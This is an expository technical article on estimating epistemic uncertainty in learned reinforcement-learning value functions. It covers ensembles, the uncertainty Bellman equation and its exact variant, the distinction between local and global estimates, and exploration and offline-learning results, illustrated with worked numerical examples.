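# Global and local uncertainty estimates for learned value functions, and how variance can mislead

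## What does it mean to be uncertain about a learned value function?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from the rewards its actions bring. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule, possibly random, that it uses to choose actions. The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the probabilities of the next reward and next state depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, multiplies the value of a reward that arrives $t$ steps later by $\gamma^t$.

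The Q-function, or value function for short, condenses all this into one number per choice. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on. An agent that has this function can improve on $\pi$ without any planning: in each state it takes the action with the highest value. The function satisfies a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

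$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma\, Q^\pi(S',A')\big]$$

Here $R$ is the immediate reward, $S'$ the next state, and $A'$ the action that $\pi$ picks there. The value of an action is, on average, its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state and action.

In a corridor of three states, action *a* moves the agent one state forward. Taking *a* in the third state moves the agent out of the corridor and earns a reward of 1. All other rewards are 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the policy that always takes *a* has the values $Q(3,a)=1$, $Q(2,a)=0.9$ and $Q(1,a)=0.81$.

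An agent that does not know the environment has to learn such numbers from recorded transitions $(s,a,r,s')$. Temporal-difference (TD) learning turns the Bellman equation into a loss for a function with parameters $\theta$, usually a neural network:

$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q_\theta(s',a')\,\big]_{\text{sg}} - Q_\theta(s,a)\Big)^2$$

The subscript "sg" (stop-gradient) means that training treats the target in brackets as a fixed number and adjusts only the prediction $Q_\theta(s,a)$. But the target contains the network's own prediction for the next state. Using that prediction in the target is called bootstrapping, which is different from the statistical bootstrap that resamples data. In the corridor, an agent that starts with a table of zeros and replaces each entry in turn with its target needs three passes. The first corrects $Q(3,a)$, the second $Q(2,a)$, and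 the third $Q(1,a)$.

TD learning also carries uncertainty back to earlier states. Suppose the third state offers another action, *b*, that the agent has never tried, and we want the value of a policy that takes *a* twice and then *b*. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede et al., 2025) analyses a chain of this sort. With no recorded transition for *b*, training never updates $Q(3,b)$, which keeps its random initial value $x$. TD learning then sets $Q(2,a)=0.9x$ and $Q(1,a)=0.81x$. These values fit every recorded transition perfectly for any $x$, so the training loss is zero even though the data do not determine the policy's value.

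### Noise in the returns, ignorance about their mean

The return is the discounted sum of rewards in a single run, and it varies from run to run when rewards, transitions or the policy involve chance. This variation is aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is about the mean return, $Q(s,a)$, which is a fixed number that the agent does not know. Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2023), in *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation*, write the distribution of returns as $p(Z\mid s,D)$ and the belief about their mean as $p(V\mid s,D)$, where $D$ is the data. The belief is a posterior, meaning a probability distribution over possible values of the mean given the data.

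*Context-Dependent Upper-Confidence Bounds for Directed Exploration* (Kumaraswamy, Schlegel and colleagues, 2018) describes a one-state world in which the difference between noise in the rewards and uncertainty about their mean is easy to compute. One action always gives a reward of 1. The other gives −5, −2, 2, 5 or 10 with equal probability, so its mean is 2 and its variance is 27.6. More data give a more exact estimate of that variance but do not reduce it. They do reduce the error in the estimated mean. The average of $n$ rewards has variance $27.6/n$, so its standard deviation is about 0.53 after 100 tries and 0.05 after 10,000.

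The distinction matters in practice when an agent explores by adding a bonus for uncertainty. The classical upper-confidence rule for bandits (decision problems with a single state) puts a bound on the unknown mean. Schmitt and colleagues point out that if it bounded the return instead, the agent would keep choosing the noisiest action forever. This happens in the example if we raise the steady payment from 1 to 3. The steady action is now better, but a bonus of one standard deviation of return noise lifts the noisy action's score from 2 to about 7.3, and the score stays there however many times the agent tries it.

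For variances, the two kinds of uncertainty add up. Clements, Robaglia and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to predict quantiles $y_i$ of the return and split their total variance, over quantiles $i$ and over plausible parameters $\theta$:

$$\operatorname{var}_{\theta,i}(y_i) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\big[\operatorname{var}_\theta(y_i)\big]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{var}_i\big[\mathbb{E}_\theta(y_i)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

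All of the variance is epistemic when there is no data, because nothing distinguishes one quantile from another, and it becomes entirely aleatoric with unlimited data, because the parameters no longer vary. Clements and colleagues recommend using the epistemic part to guide exploration, where the aleatoric part is irrelevant or even harmful, and using the aleatoric part for policies that must avoid risk.

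An agent can know its environment perfectly and still have epistemic uncertainty about its learned value function. For example, it may have the complete rules of a board game but use a value network that never trained on anything like the current position. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) makes the general point that this uncertainty depends on the value function's training data, and that a perfect model of the environment does not make up for gaps in that data.

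### The variance of an ensemble and its three uses

Bayesian inference would supply the posterior over value functions, but for large networks it is generally intractable, as Zanger (2026), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observes. The common substitute is an ensemble: $K$ networks that learn the same task from different random starts. Their predictions $Q_1,\dots,Q_K$ at a state-action pair give a mean and a variance,

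$$\bar Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q_k(s,a), \qquad \sigma^2(s,a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(Q_k(s,a)-\bar Q(s,a)\big)^2,$$

and the variance stands in for epistemic uncertainty. In the corridor, let five tables start with the values −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 for the untried action. After training, the variance is 0.5 at $(3,b)$, 0.405 at $(2,a)$ and 0.328 at $(1,a)$. At $(3,a)$, where every table has learned the reward of 1, it is zero.

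The formula for the variance does not include the amount of data. The variance shrinks with experience only if training makes the networks' predictions converge where data are plentiful, and it stays high where data are missing only if training leaves the predictions different there. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) sets out both behaviors as requirements for an epistemic estimate. An agent should become more confident in an environment as it trains there longer, and it should be less confident in environments very different from those it trained in. A table with independent random entries meets both requirements automatically, but a neural network may not, because it uses the same parameters for many states.

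The kind of model in the ensemble also matters. In the work of Charpentier and colleagues, each network predicts both a mean and a spread, and the average of the spreads serves as the aleatoric estimate, which keeps aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separate. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that the variance of an ensemble of learned environment models includes both the noise of the real dynamics and the disagreement between models. A method that uses this total variance as a penalty therefore penalizes both.

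An exploring agent adds the uncertainty to the value. A poorly known action could be better than it looks, so the agent may take the action with the highest $\bar Q + c\,\sigma$, where $\bar Q$ is the action's mean value, $\sigma$ is its uncertainty as a standard deviation, and $c$ is a constant. The agent may instead add randomness. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues, 2018) draws a number from a standard normal distribution for each action, multiplies it by $\sigma$, adds $\bar Q$, and takes the action with the highest result, so uncertain actions are sometimes chosen. In both methods, the added term should shrink as the agent learns.

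Offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset, subtracts uncertainty instead of adding it. If the TD target uses the next action with the highest estimated value, and the dataset lacks that action, the estimate may be far too high. Bootstrapping passes the error back to earlier states, and the agent collects no new experience that could correct it. Subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty from the target counters this overestimation. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026), for example, uses the ensemble's mean value minus $\kappa$ times its standard deviation in the targets.

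The right value of $\kappa$ is not obvious, and a badly scaled penalty does harm however good the variance estimate is. In Upadhyay's tests on simulated walking and hopping robots, which used a single random seed, $\kappa=1$ gave normalised scores of 77.4 on one walking dataset and 13.7 on a hopping dataset, compared with 82.5 and 58.1 without any penalty. Setting $\kappa$ separately for each task gave an average of 59.4 over four tasks, against 57.7 with no penalty, a gap too small to be conclusive with one seed.

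Finally, uncertainty can be a reason not to act. Zanger and colleagues test agents on small grid worlds where the best strategy includes rejecting tasks the agent cannot perform. The agent declines a task when its uncertainty estimate is above some threshold. Charpentier and colleagues similarly ask an agent to flag states unlike those it was trained on.

A variance that is too large wastes exploration, makes an offline agent too cautious and causes feasible tasks to be rejected. These problems are usually visible. A variance that is too small where the agent has no data is worse, because an exploring agent then skips actions it should try and an offline agent relies on a value that no data supports.

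### Reach, computation and statistic

Building an uncertainty estimate for a value function involves three separate choices, which the literature often conflates: the estimate's scope, how the agent computes it, and which number the agent reports.

Uncertainty estimates differ in their reach. A local, or one-step, estimate, sometimes called myopic, covers only the immediate reward and the next state at a given state-action pair. In the corridor, it is zero at $(1,a)$ once the agent knows that the corridor is deterministic, because its records then determine both. A long-horizon estimate also covers the later steps of the policy. At the same pair it is 0.328, because the unknown action lies two steps ahead. Zanger and colleagues computed such a variance from 128 Q-functions on their own chain, for policies that take the untried action with different probabilities. The variance was highest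 in the early states, from which a policy has many chances to take the untried action, and low near the end of the chain.

A joint estimate shows how the values at different pairs depend on each other, which a list of variances cannot. In each of the five tables, $Q(1,a)$ is exactly 0.9 times $Q(2,a)$, so the difference $Q(1,a) - 0.9\,Q(2,a)$ is always zero and has zero variance. Someone who had only the variances, 0.328 and 0.405, and assumed the two errors were independent would calculate the variance of that difference as 0.656.

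Charpentier and colleagues distinguish sampling-based from sampling-free methods of estimating uncertainty. Sampling-based methods compute a statistic from the outputs of several functions, or of several random passes through one network. Sampling-free methods produce an estimate without these repeated draws, often in a single pass, though they still need training data.

Variance is the usual statistic for summarizing uncertainty, but there are others, such as the entropy of the belief or the lowest prediction in the ensemble. *Model based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 2013; originally from 1999) uses the value of perfect information: the gain in expected reward if the agent were to learn the true value of an action. That gain is zero whenever the knowledge could not change the agent's choice. In one of the paper's mazes, each delivered flag adds 1 point and a trap subtracts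 10. The agents stopped visiting the trap after a few tries. They were still uncertain about its value, but it was probably bad, and finding out exactly how bad was not worth the points they would lose.

Ensembles are one example of how these choices combine. Another is the uncertainty Bellman equation, which recursively adds up one-step uncertainties over future steps. A third, random network distillation, estimates uncertainty from the error of a network trained to copy a fixed, randomly initialized network. Universal value-function uncertainties adapt that idea to TD learning.

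| Method | Reach | Computation | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of Q-functions | whole future | several sampled functions | variance |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation | whole future | sample-free, given the one-step uncertainties | upper bound on a variance |
| Random network distillation | one step | sample-free | squared copying error |
| Universal value-function uncertainties | whole future | sample-free | squared prediction error |

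The variances of individual state-action pairs don't show how their values vary together across the ensemble. Each member assigns a value to every pair, so a user who keeps the individual predictions can compute the covariance between any two pairs, but this information is lost if only the variances are kept.

### What authors mean by "local" and "global"

The words "local" and "global" have no fixed meaning in this literature. Dearden and colleagues use them to describe ways of sampling. Their agent maintains a posterior over entire MDPs. Global sampling draws $k$ MDPs from this posterior and solves each one to get $k$ values for every state-action pair. The values from one draw jointly satisfy the Bellman equation, which preserves the dependence between them.

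Global sampling requires repeatedly solving whole environments. A variant reduces this computation by repairing the sampled environments. After each new transition, it redraws only the probabilities at the state-action pair just visited and updates the values that the change affects. In a maze of 56 states, full global sampling performed best but took about ten times as much computation as repair.

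Local sampling, in the same paper, keeps a separate distribution of values for each state-action pair. To update one, the agent draws a reward, transition probabilities and next-state values, and combines them using the Bellman equation. It draws the next-state values independently. Dearden and colleagues admit that this is wrong in general, because the Bellman equation correlates those values, but they hope that the discount will weaken the dependence. They left testing local sampling to future work, so the paper offers no evidence on whether the discount has this effect.

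Both kinds of sampling cover the whole future, but they differ in whether the values at different state-action pairs are sampled jointly. O'Donoghue and colleagues instead use "local" for uncertainty about a single step and "global" for uncertainty about the value, which their recursion builds up from the single steps. Yet their approximate posterior is a normal distribution with a diagonal covariance matrix, so the errors at different pairs are independent. Their global estimate has a long horizon but is not joint, and in that respect it is closer to what Dearden and colleagues called local.

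In other papers "global" simply means "the same everywhere". Upadhyay uses it for methods that apply one fixed degree of caution to every state, and argues for caution that varies with the coverage of the data. The method that Kumaraswamy and colleagues propose, Upper-Confidence Least-Squares, rests on a similar contrast between a noise level that depends on the state and a single global one. It applies to value functions that are linear in a vector of features $x$, with learned weights $w_T$ after $T$ steps. With probability at least $1-p$, and apart from a small term that vanishes as data accumulate, the value $x^\top w^*$ under the weights $w^*$ that TD learning is after obeys

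$$x^\top w^* \le x^\top w_T + \sqrt{\tfrac{p+1}{p}}\,\sqrt{x^\top C\,x}.$$

The matrix $C$ describes the random error in the learned weights, and the algorithm estimates it from observed TD errors. Noisy rewards or transitions produce large TD errors, which widen the bound. The derivation uses Chebyshev's inequality, which is loose but does not require independent samples. The alternative version assumes that the noise has the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every state.

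In the one-state world, estimating each action's mean with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 110 tries of the noisy action and one try of the steady one. If the agent assumes that both actions are equally noisy, the pooled variance of 13.8 implies about 55 tries of each, which is far too many for the steady action and half as many as the noisy one requires. Noise is different from ignorance, but it determines how fast ignorance declines with more tries. An estimate of epistemic uncertainty therefore needs the noise level for each state and action.

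Kumaraswamy and colleagues compared the two versions on River Swim, a standard exploration problem with an easily reached reward of 0.005 downstream and a reward of 1 upstream, against the current. Over 50,000 steps, averaged across 100 runs, the state-dependent version reached the optimal policy at every confidence level they tried, from $p=0.1$ down to $p=0.00001$, though more slowly for small $p$. The version with a global variance greatly overestimated the uncertainty and performed poorly. This is one comparison in one small domain, and the bound holds for a fixed policy, whereas a learning agent keeps changing its policy. Still, the result shows that using a global variance does not by itself improve an uncertainty estimate.

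In the state-dependent version, the estimated variance can fall even in regions the agent has never visited. Early in training the agent stays near its starting point, so features that are active only elsewhere contribute a long series of zeros to the average that forms $C$. To address this, Kumaraswamy and colleagues update an entry of $C$ only when the agent is, or has recently been, where the corresponding features are active, and they set the initial variances to the largest value observed so far.

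## How does uncertainty about single steps become uncertainty about long-run value?

In the corridor, the agent knows everything about the first step, yet the value of that step still has a variance of 0.328. An agent that considered only one-step uncertainty would find nothing to investigate in the first two states and might never reach the untried action. The agent needs a rule that carries uncertainty back from the step where it arises to the steps that lead there.

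### The uncertainty Bellman equation

O'Donoghue and colleagues derive such a rule for episodes of at most $H$ steps, without discounting. The agent holds a posterior over the mean reward $\mu(s,a)$ and the transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of every pair. Drawing one $\hat\mu$ and one $\hat P$ from it and solving the Bellman equation for a fixed policy $\pi$ gives one plausible value function:

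$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat\mu(s,a) + \sum_{s',a'} \pi(a'\mid s')\,\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat Q(s',a')$$

The aim is to bound the variance of $\hat Q(s,a)$ over such draws. The derivation assumes that no state recurs within an episode and that mean rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, so every value has magnitude at most $Q_{\max} = H R_{\max}$. The proof also assumes, though the paper does not list this, that beliefs about different states are independent, and that beliefs about the reward and the transitions at a given state-action pair are independent of each other. Under these assumptions, the value of the next pair depends only on states after $s$, so it is independent of $\hat\mu(s,a)$ and $\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)$.

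The proof has three steps. Independence first splits the variance into a reward part and a future part:

$$\operatorname{var}\hat Q(s,a) = \operatorname{var}\hat\mu(s,a) + \operatorname{var}\Big(\sum_{s',a'} \pi\,\hat P\,\hat Q(s',a')\Big)$$

Next, let $\bar P$ be the posterior mean of $\hat P$. The weights $\pi\bar P$ sum to one, so the sum in brackets is a weighted average of the terms $\hat P\hat Q/\bar P$. The square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares (Jensen's inequality), so the future part is at most $\sum \pi\bar P\,\operatorname{var}(\hat P\hat Q)/\bar P^2$. Finally, because $\hat P$ and the next value are independent,

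$$\operatorname{var}(\hat P\hat Q) = \operatorname{var}(\hat P)\,\mathbb{E}[\hat Q^2] + \bar P^2\operatorname{var}(\hat Q) \le Q_{\max}^2\operatorname{var}(\hat P) + \bar P^2\operatorname{var}(\hat Q).$$

Putting the pieces together gives

$$\operatorname{var}\hat Q(s,a) \le \nu(s,a) + \sum_{s',a'} \pi\,\bar P\,\operatorname{var}\hat Q(s',a'), \qquad \nu(s,a) = \operatorname{var}\hat\mu(s,a) + Q_{\max}^2\sum_{s'}\frac{\operatorname{var}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)}{\bar P(s'\mid s,a)}.$$

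The local uncertainty $\nu$ involves only the pair $(s,a)$ itself. The uncertainty Bellman equation turns the inequality into an equation for a new quantity $u$:

$$u(s,a) = \nu(s,a) + \sum_{s',a'} \pi(a'\mid s')\,\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\,u(s',a')$$

Its solution $u$ is an upper bound on the posterior variance. Both are zero at the end of the episode. Now suppose $u$ is at least the variance at every possible next state-action pair. Then the right-hand side is at least as large with $u$ as with the variances, and with the variances it is already at least $\operatorname{var}\hat Q(s,a)$, so $u(s,a)$ is too. Repeating this step backwards from the end proves the bound for the whole episode.

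A discount factor $\gamma$ multiplies the future term by $\gamma^2$, because scaling a quantity by $\gamma$ scales its variance by $\gamma^2$. In the corridor, a local uncertainty of 0.5 at the untried action becomes $0.81 \times 0.5 = 0.405$ one step earlier and 0.328 two steps earlier. These are the variances of the five tables. The bound is exact here because the transitions are deterministic and the agent knows them.

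### Local terms from counts and from features

In a small environment the agent can count its visits $n$ to each pair. With normal rewards and a normal prior, the variance of the mean reward is at most $\sigma_r^2/n$, where $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance of the rewards. A Dirichlet prior, the usual choice for probabilities that must sum to one, limits the sum over next states to $|S|/n$, where $|S|$ is the number of states reachable from the pair in one step. Together,

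$$\nu(s,a) \le \frac{\sigma_r^2 + Q_{\max}^2\,|S|}{n}.$$

The second part, from the transitions, usually dominates. With ten steps, two possible next states, $R_{\max}=1$ and a reward variance of 1, $Q_{\max}$ is 10 and the transitions contribute 200 to the numerator. After 100 visits to every state-action pair, the local term is 2.01. Over ten steps this adds up to 20.1, a standard deviation of about 4.5 for a value that must lie between −10 and 10. This bound is too loose to help much, so in practice O'Donoghue and colleagues use $\beta^2/n$ and tune $\beta$, which loses the guarantee.

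Counts are no help where states rarely repeat, as with camera images. Suppose instead that the value is linear in features $\phi(s)$, with separate weights for each action, and let the rows of $\Phi_a$ be the features of all states in which the agent took action $a$. If the training targets have independent noise of variance 1, least squares gives weights with covariance $(\Phi_a^\top\Phi_a)^{-1}$, and the local term becomes

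$$\nu(s,a) = \beta^2\,\phi(s)^\top(\Phi_a^\top\Phi_a)^{-1}\phi(s).$$

With one feature per state, this is again $\beta^2/n$. When states share features, a state the agent has never visited can have a small local term. If the agent has seen the features $(1,0)$ a hundred times and $(0,1)$ once, any new state with features $(1,0)$ has a local term of $0.01\beta^2$, as though the agent had visited it a hundred times.

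For a neural network, O'Donoghue and colleagues use the outputs of the last hidden layer as features and ignore any uncertainty about those features. They consider this an advantage because a network trained on rewards learns to ignore irrelevant changes, such as a new background in a video game, so these changes do not attract exploration. But the network will also ignore important differences it has not yet learned to detect, so the local term will be small in a state that is new in one of those ways.

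### Adding variances or adding standard deviations

Suppose an episode has 100 undiscounted steps, and the agent's estimate of each step's mean reward has an error with standard deviation 0.1. If the errors are independent, their variances of 0.01 add up to 1, so the total has a standard deviation of 1, as the recursion gives. Many exploration methods instead add a bonus to the reward at every step, proportional to that step's standard deviation. If the constant of proportionality is 1, the bonuses add up to 10.

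O'Donoghue and colleagues built a small problem to show how the larger number slows learning. One action gives a single reward with variance $\sigma^2$. The other leads through a chain of $H$ states whose rewards each have variance $\sigma^2/H$. After $n$ tries of each action, both value estimates have variance $\sigma^2/n$, but the bonuses along the chain sum to $\sigma\sqrt{H/n}$, which is $\sqrt H$ times the true standard deviation. The agent has to try the chain $H$ times as often as the single reward before the two bonuses are equal. In a simulation with ten chain states and 500 random seeds, the single reward was better on average, and the agent using the recursion learned to prefer it much sooner than the agent using bonuses.

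The chain's rewards are independent by construction. If all 100 errors in the first example were instead the same error, as when a reward model misjudges a floor texture that covers the whole route, the total would have a standard deviation of 10. Adding standard deviations would then be correct, and the recursion's answer would be ten times too small. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the total is $1 + 99\rho$, so even a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 1 to 3.3.

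Revisited states have the same effect. Suppose an agent stays in one state forever, with $\gamma = 0.99$, and its estimate of the reward there has an error with standard deviation 0.1. The error in the value is the reward error divided by $1-\gamma$, so its standard deviation is 10. The recursion instead gives a variance of $0.01/(1-\gamma^2) \approx 0.50$, or a standard deviation of 0.71.

A standard way to handle revisited states is to give each state a separate copy for every time step, which turns any environment with a finite horizon into one without loops. The copies satisfy the independence assumption only if the agent learns about each one separately. Most agents pool their data across time steps, so their estimates have the same error in every copy.

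The recursion is therefore safe only where errors at successive steps are roughly independent, as in a table with separate counts for each state-action pair and few returns to the same state. Later work such as *Mind Dreamer* (2026) still relies on this assumption. It uses a similar recursion with a $\gamma^2$ discount for learned world models, and adds the variances of future "informational shocks" on the grounds that they are independent in a Markovian environment. But the Markov property concerns randomness in the environment. Errors in a learned model come from shared parameters and limited data, and they can be strongly correlated even when the environment is Markovian.

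### An exact recursion

Even when the assumptions hold, the bound can be too high. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, replace it with an equation whose solution equals the posterior variance. They start from a tighter bound by Zhou, Li and Wang (2020), which uses the agent's mean values in place of the crude constant $Q_{\max}$. For state values $V$, known rewards and a posterior over transition functions $p$ with mean $\bar p$, both equations have the form

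$$U(s) = \gamma^2\Big(\nu(s) + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\;s'\sim\bar p}\big[U(s')\big]\Big)$$

and differ only in the local term:

$$\nu_{\text{bound}}(s) = \operatorname{var}_{p}\Big[\sum_{a,s'}\pi\,p\,\bar V(s')\Big], \qquad \nu_{\text{exact}}(s) = \operatorname{var}_{s'\sim\bar p}\big[\bar V(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\operatorname{var}_{s'\sim p}\big[V_p(s')\big]\Big].$$

Here $V_p$ is the value function under one sampled transition function, and $\bar V$ is the mean of $V_p$ over the samples. The first part of the exact term is the variance of the mean value over the next states. The second part subtracts the variance due to chance alone, averaged over plausible environments. If the rewards are also unknown, the variance of the mean reward is added.

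The exact term can be negative, even though it is used to compute a variance. For example, suppose a state leads to one of two next states with a known probability of one half each, and let $\gamma=1$. The two next values have the same mean and independent errors of variance 1. The value of the first state is their average, so its variance is $0.25+0.25=0.5$. The recursion instead carries back the average of the two variances, which is 1. The bound adds a local term of zero, because the agent knows the transition probabilities, so it gives 1. The exact term is $0-0.5=-0.5$, which brings the total down to the correct 0.5. If the two next states had identical errors, the errors would not cancel, so the exact term would be zero and the variance would be 1.

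Luis and colleagues prove that the difference between the two local terms is

$$\nu_{\text{bound}}(s) - \nu_{\text{exact}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_p\Big[\operatorname{var}_{s'\sim p}\big[V_p(s') - \bar V(s')\big]\Big] \ge 0.$$

The gap between the bound and the true variance closes if both the policy and the environment are deterministic, or if the agent already knows the next values. In the paper's numerical example, one state leads to a second with a mean probability of 0.65, and the value of the second has a variance of 25. The recursion therefore carries back $0.65\times25=16.25$. Adding the bound's local term of 5.0 gives 21.3. The exact local term is −0.6, which gives a true variance of 15.7, so the bound is about 36% too high.

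The equation is exact only when errors at successive steps are independent. It does handle errors shared among alternative next states, as the coin flip shows. But in the 100-step example, where all steps share a single reward error, it gives a standard deviation of 1, as the older recursion does, while the correct value is 10.

### Tests against the ensemble's own variance

To estimate the exact local term, Luis and colleagues draw $N$ environments from the posterior, solve the Bellman equation in each and use the resulting $N$ value functions. The agent could instead take the variance of these $N$ values directly. In the tabular case, the exact method solves $N+2$ Bellman equations and the plain variance needs $N+1$, so the recursion is worth using only if it gives better estimates from a small number of draws.

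The first test was DeepSea, an $L\times L$ grid in which the agent moves down one row at each step and chooses left or right. Each move right incurs a penalty of $0.01/L$, and only an agent that always goes right finds the reward of 1 in the bottom corner. With $L=30$, an agent moving at random has less than a 1 in 500 million chance of reaching it. Each method ran for 1,000 episodes with five random seeds, an ensemble of five, and the same rule of adding one standard deviation to the mean value. The exact recursion had the lowest regret (the total reward lost relative to the best policy) at every grid size, ahead of the bound, the plain ensemble variance and posterior sampling, a method that acts optimally for a single sampled environment. It performed well even with an ensemble of two, while the plain variance improved as the ensemble grew.

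The second test was a maze of seven connected rooms with 181 states, where moves fail 5% of the time and the agent can return to places it has been. The largest reward, 1, is in the rightmost room, with smaller rewards of 0.01 at the start and 0.1 on the far left. Over 5,000 episodes and ten seeds, the exact recursion again had the lowest regret. Plain ensemble variance did much worse than either recursion. Luis and colleagues attribute this to its larger estimates, which prolong exploration.

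Lower regret does not establish that the smaller estimates are more accurate. These tests sample environments from the agent's actual posterior, so the variance of a fixed policy's value across those environments estimates the posterior variance without assuming independence or the absence of loops. The maze has loops, and the recursion's estimates may be too low there. Alternatively, the plain variance may be too high for the policies the agent chooses, because a search for high uncertainty favors policies whose values happen to differ widely across the five sampled environments. On DeepSea, every method's regret rose when Luis and colleagues gave uncertainty more weight, so a method with smaller estimates has an advantage at any given weight.

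They also clip the local term from below, because the computed variance could turn negative when the assumptions are violated. When the theory applies, clipping at zero, as in the maze, keeps the result between the exact solution and the older bound. On DeepSea, they found that a lower limit of −0.05 worked better.

For continuous control, a neural network learns the recursion from transitions generated by the ensemble of environment models. One task was to swing up a pendulum, with rewards only near the upright position and a penalty for every use of force. Over 75 episodes and ten seeds, at three levels of noise, the exact recursion was the most robust method and beat the bound at every level. Using plain ensemble variance led to too much exploration. An agent that used only the ensemble's mean, with no bonus, was a strong competitor, both here and on three simulated walking robots where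 the recursion brought modest gains. Luis and colleagues decline to draw broad conclusions from these results.

### When a network learns the recursion

The largest test of the original equation also used a neural network. O'Donoghue and colleagues gave DQN, a standard deep Q-learning agent, a second output that learns $u$, and used that output to randomize the agent's choice of actions. They trained each version on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames, with three seeds per game. The new agent beat ordinary DQN in 51 games and ran about 10% slower.

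| Agent | Median score, % of human | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|
| DQN with random exploration | 79 | 21 |
| DQN with a standard-deviation bonus in the reward | 77 | 24 |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation, 1-step updates | 95 | 26 |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation, 150-step updates | 126 | 35 |

The gain from longer updates suggests that how fast uncertainty propagates backward matters a great deal. The comparison with the bonus agent is harder to interpret, because that agent kept DQN's random exploration while the others used the estimated uncertainty to sample actions. The scores also do not confirm the theorem, because Atari states can recur, the policy keeps changing, and the network solves the recursion only approximately. O'Donoghue and colleagues write that this puts the method "firmly in the territory of heuristic".

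The update rule can leave untried actions with almost no exploration bonus. The network learns $u(s,a)$ only from steps in which the agent took action $a$ in state $s$. The local term would be large for an untried action, but the agent doesn't compute that term when choosing. It uses the network's output, which depends on the initial weights and on what the network has learned elsewhere. If that output is near zero, the action gets almost no bonus until the agent has taken it once, and earlier states inherit almost no uncertainty from it. In the corridor, an agent that always takes *a* in the third state would pass back the shrinking uncertainty of *a* but never that of *b*.

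*Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) describes a different weakness of the refined local term. $\nu_{\text{bound}}$ measures how much the mean value changes between the next states that different models predict. If the mean value function is flat, $\nu_{\text{bound}}$ is zero however much the models disagree, and the exact term is never larger. A value function is typically flat before the agent has found any reward, which is when the agent most needs to explore. Across many environments, the local terms were around 0.001 even where the individual value networks disagreed strongly, and a network had trouble learning from signals that small.

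They solve this by using the variance of the value ensemble itself as the local term. This takes less compute and gives a stronger signal, but it counts the same uncertainty repeatedly, because that variance already covers the whole future. If the ensemble variance is the same everywhere and $\gamma=0.99$, the recursion multiplies it by about 49 and the standard deviation by about 7. The bound is therefore deliberately inflated, and the equation is no longer exact.

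The inflated version nonetheless performed best on four of six control tasks with rare rewards and a penalty for each action, measured after 500 episodes with five seeds. On one pendulum task, agents that followed only the mean never explored enough to find the reward, and agents that used plain ensemble variance found it with only some seeds.

Luis and colleagues also subtracted the uncertainty in offline learning, on twelve datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded robot simulations. The average normalized score was 70.2, compared with 66.8 for their own implementation of MOPO, an earlier method that penalizes uncertainty in the environment model, and 79.3 for CBOP, the strongest method in the comparison. The version that scored 70.2 also took the lower of two value predictions as a precaution. Without that precaution the average was 70.4, so the penalty alone was enough on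 average. These results favor carrying uncertainty back through time, but they are weak evidence of how accurate the variance is, because this version overstates it by design.

### Keeping the covariance, or giving up the variance

One way to address the independence problem is to track how errors at different states vary together. *Generalized Kalman filter based temporal difference reinforcement learning* (2026) updates a posterior covariance of the value function along with its mean. Unlike a separate variance for each state-action pair, a covariance can represent the shared reward error in the 100-step example. But a full covariance matrix is large, with 262,450 distinct entries for the 724 state-action pairs in the seven-room maze. For deep networks, *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) finds separate difficulties in representing uncertainty, propagating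 it, and optimizing a policy for it.

Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, drop the variance recursion altogether. Their agent computes a one-step epistemic uncertainty $\mathcal{E}(s,a)$, divides it by its maximum to get a weight $P_U$ between 0 and 1, and plans with the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \big(1-P_U(s,a)\big)\,\bar r(s,a) + P_U(s,a)\,\mathcal{E}(s,a).$$

In unfamiliar states, the agent mostly seeks uncertainty and ignores its unreliable reward estimate $\bar r$. As it learns, $\bar r$ comes to influence its choices more than uncertainty does. The ordinary Bellman equation propagates both uncertainty and estimated reward to the values of earlier states.

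The uncertainty $\mathcal{E}$ behaves like a standard deviation and shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so this method adds standard deviations along the path, the practice that the chain example was meant to discredit. Ma and Lee nevertheless prove that, for $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps, its regret is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt{SAT}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}} + \frac{S^2A}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The first term matches the best that any algorithm can guarantee, and it dominates once $T$ reaches about $S^3A/(1-\gamma)$. Efficient exploration in this sense does not require an accurate posterior variance of the value. The guarantee takes a long time to become tight, though: with the 181 states and four actions of the seven-room maze and $\gamma=0.99$, the threshold is about 2.4 billion steps.

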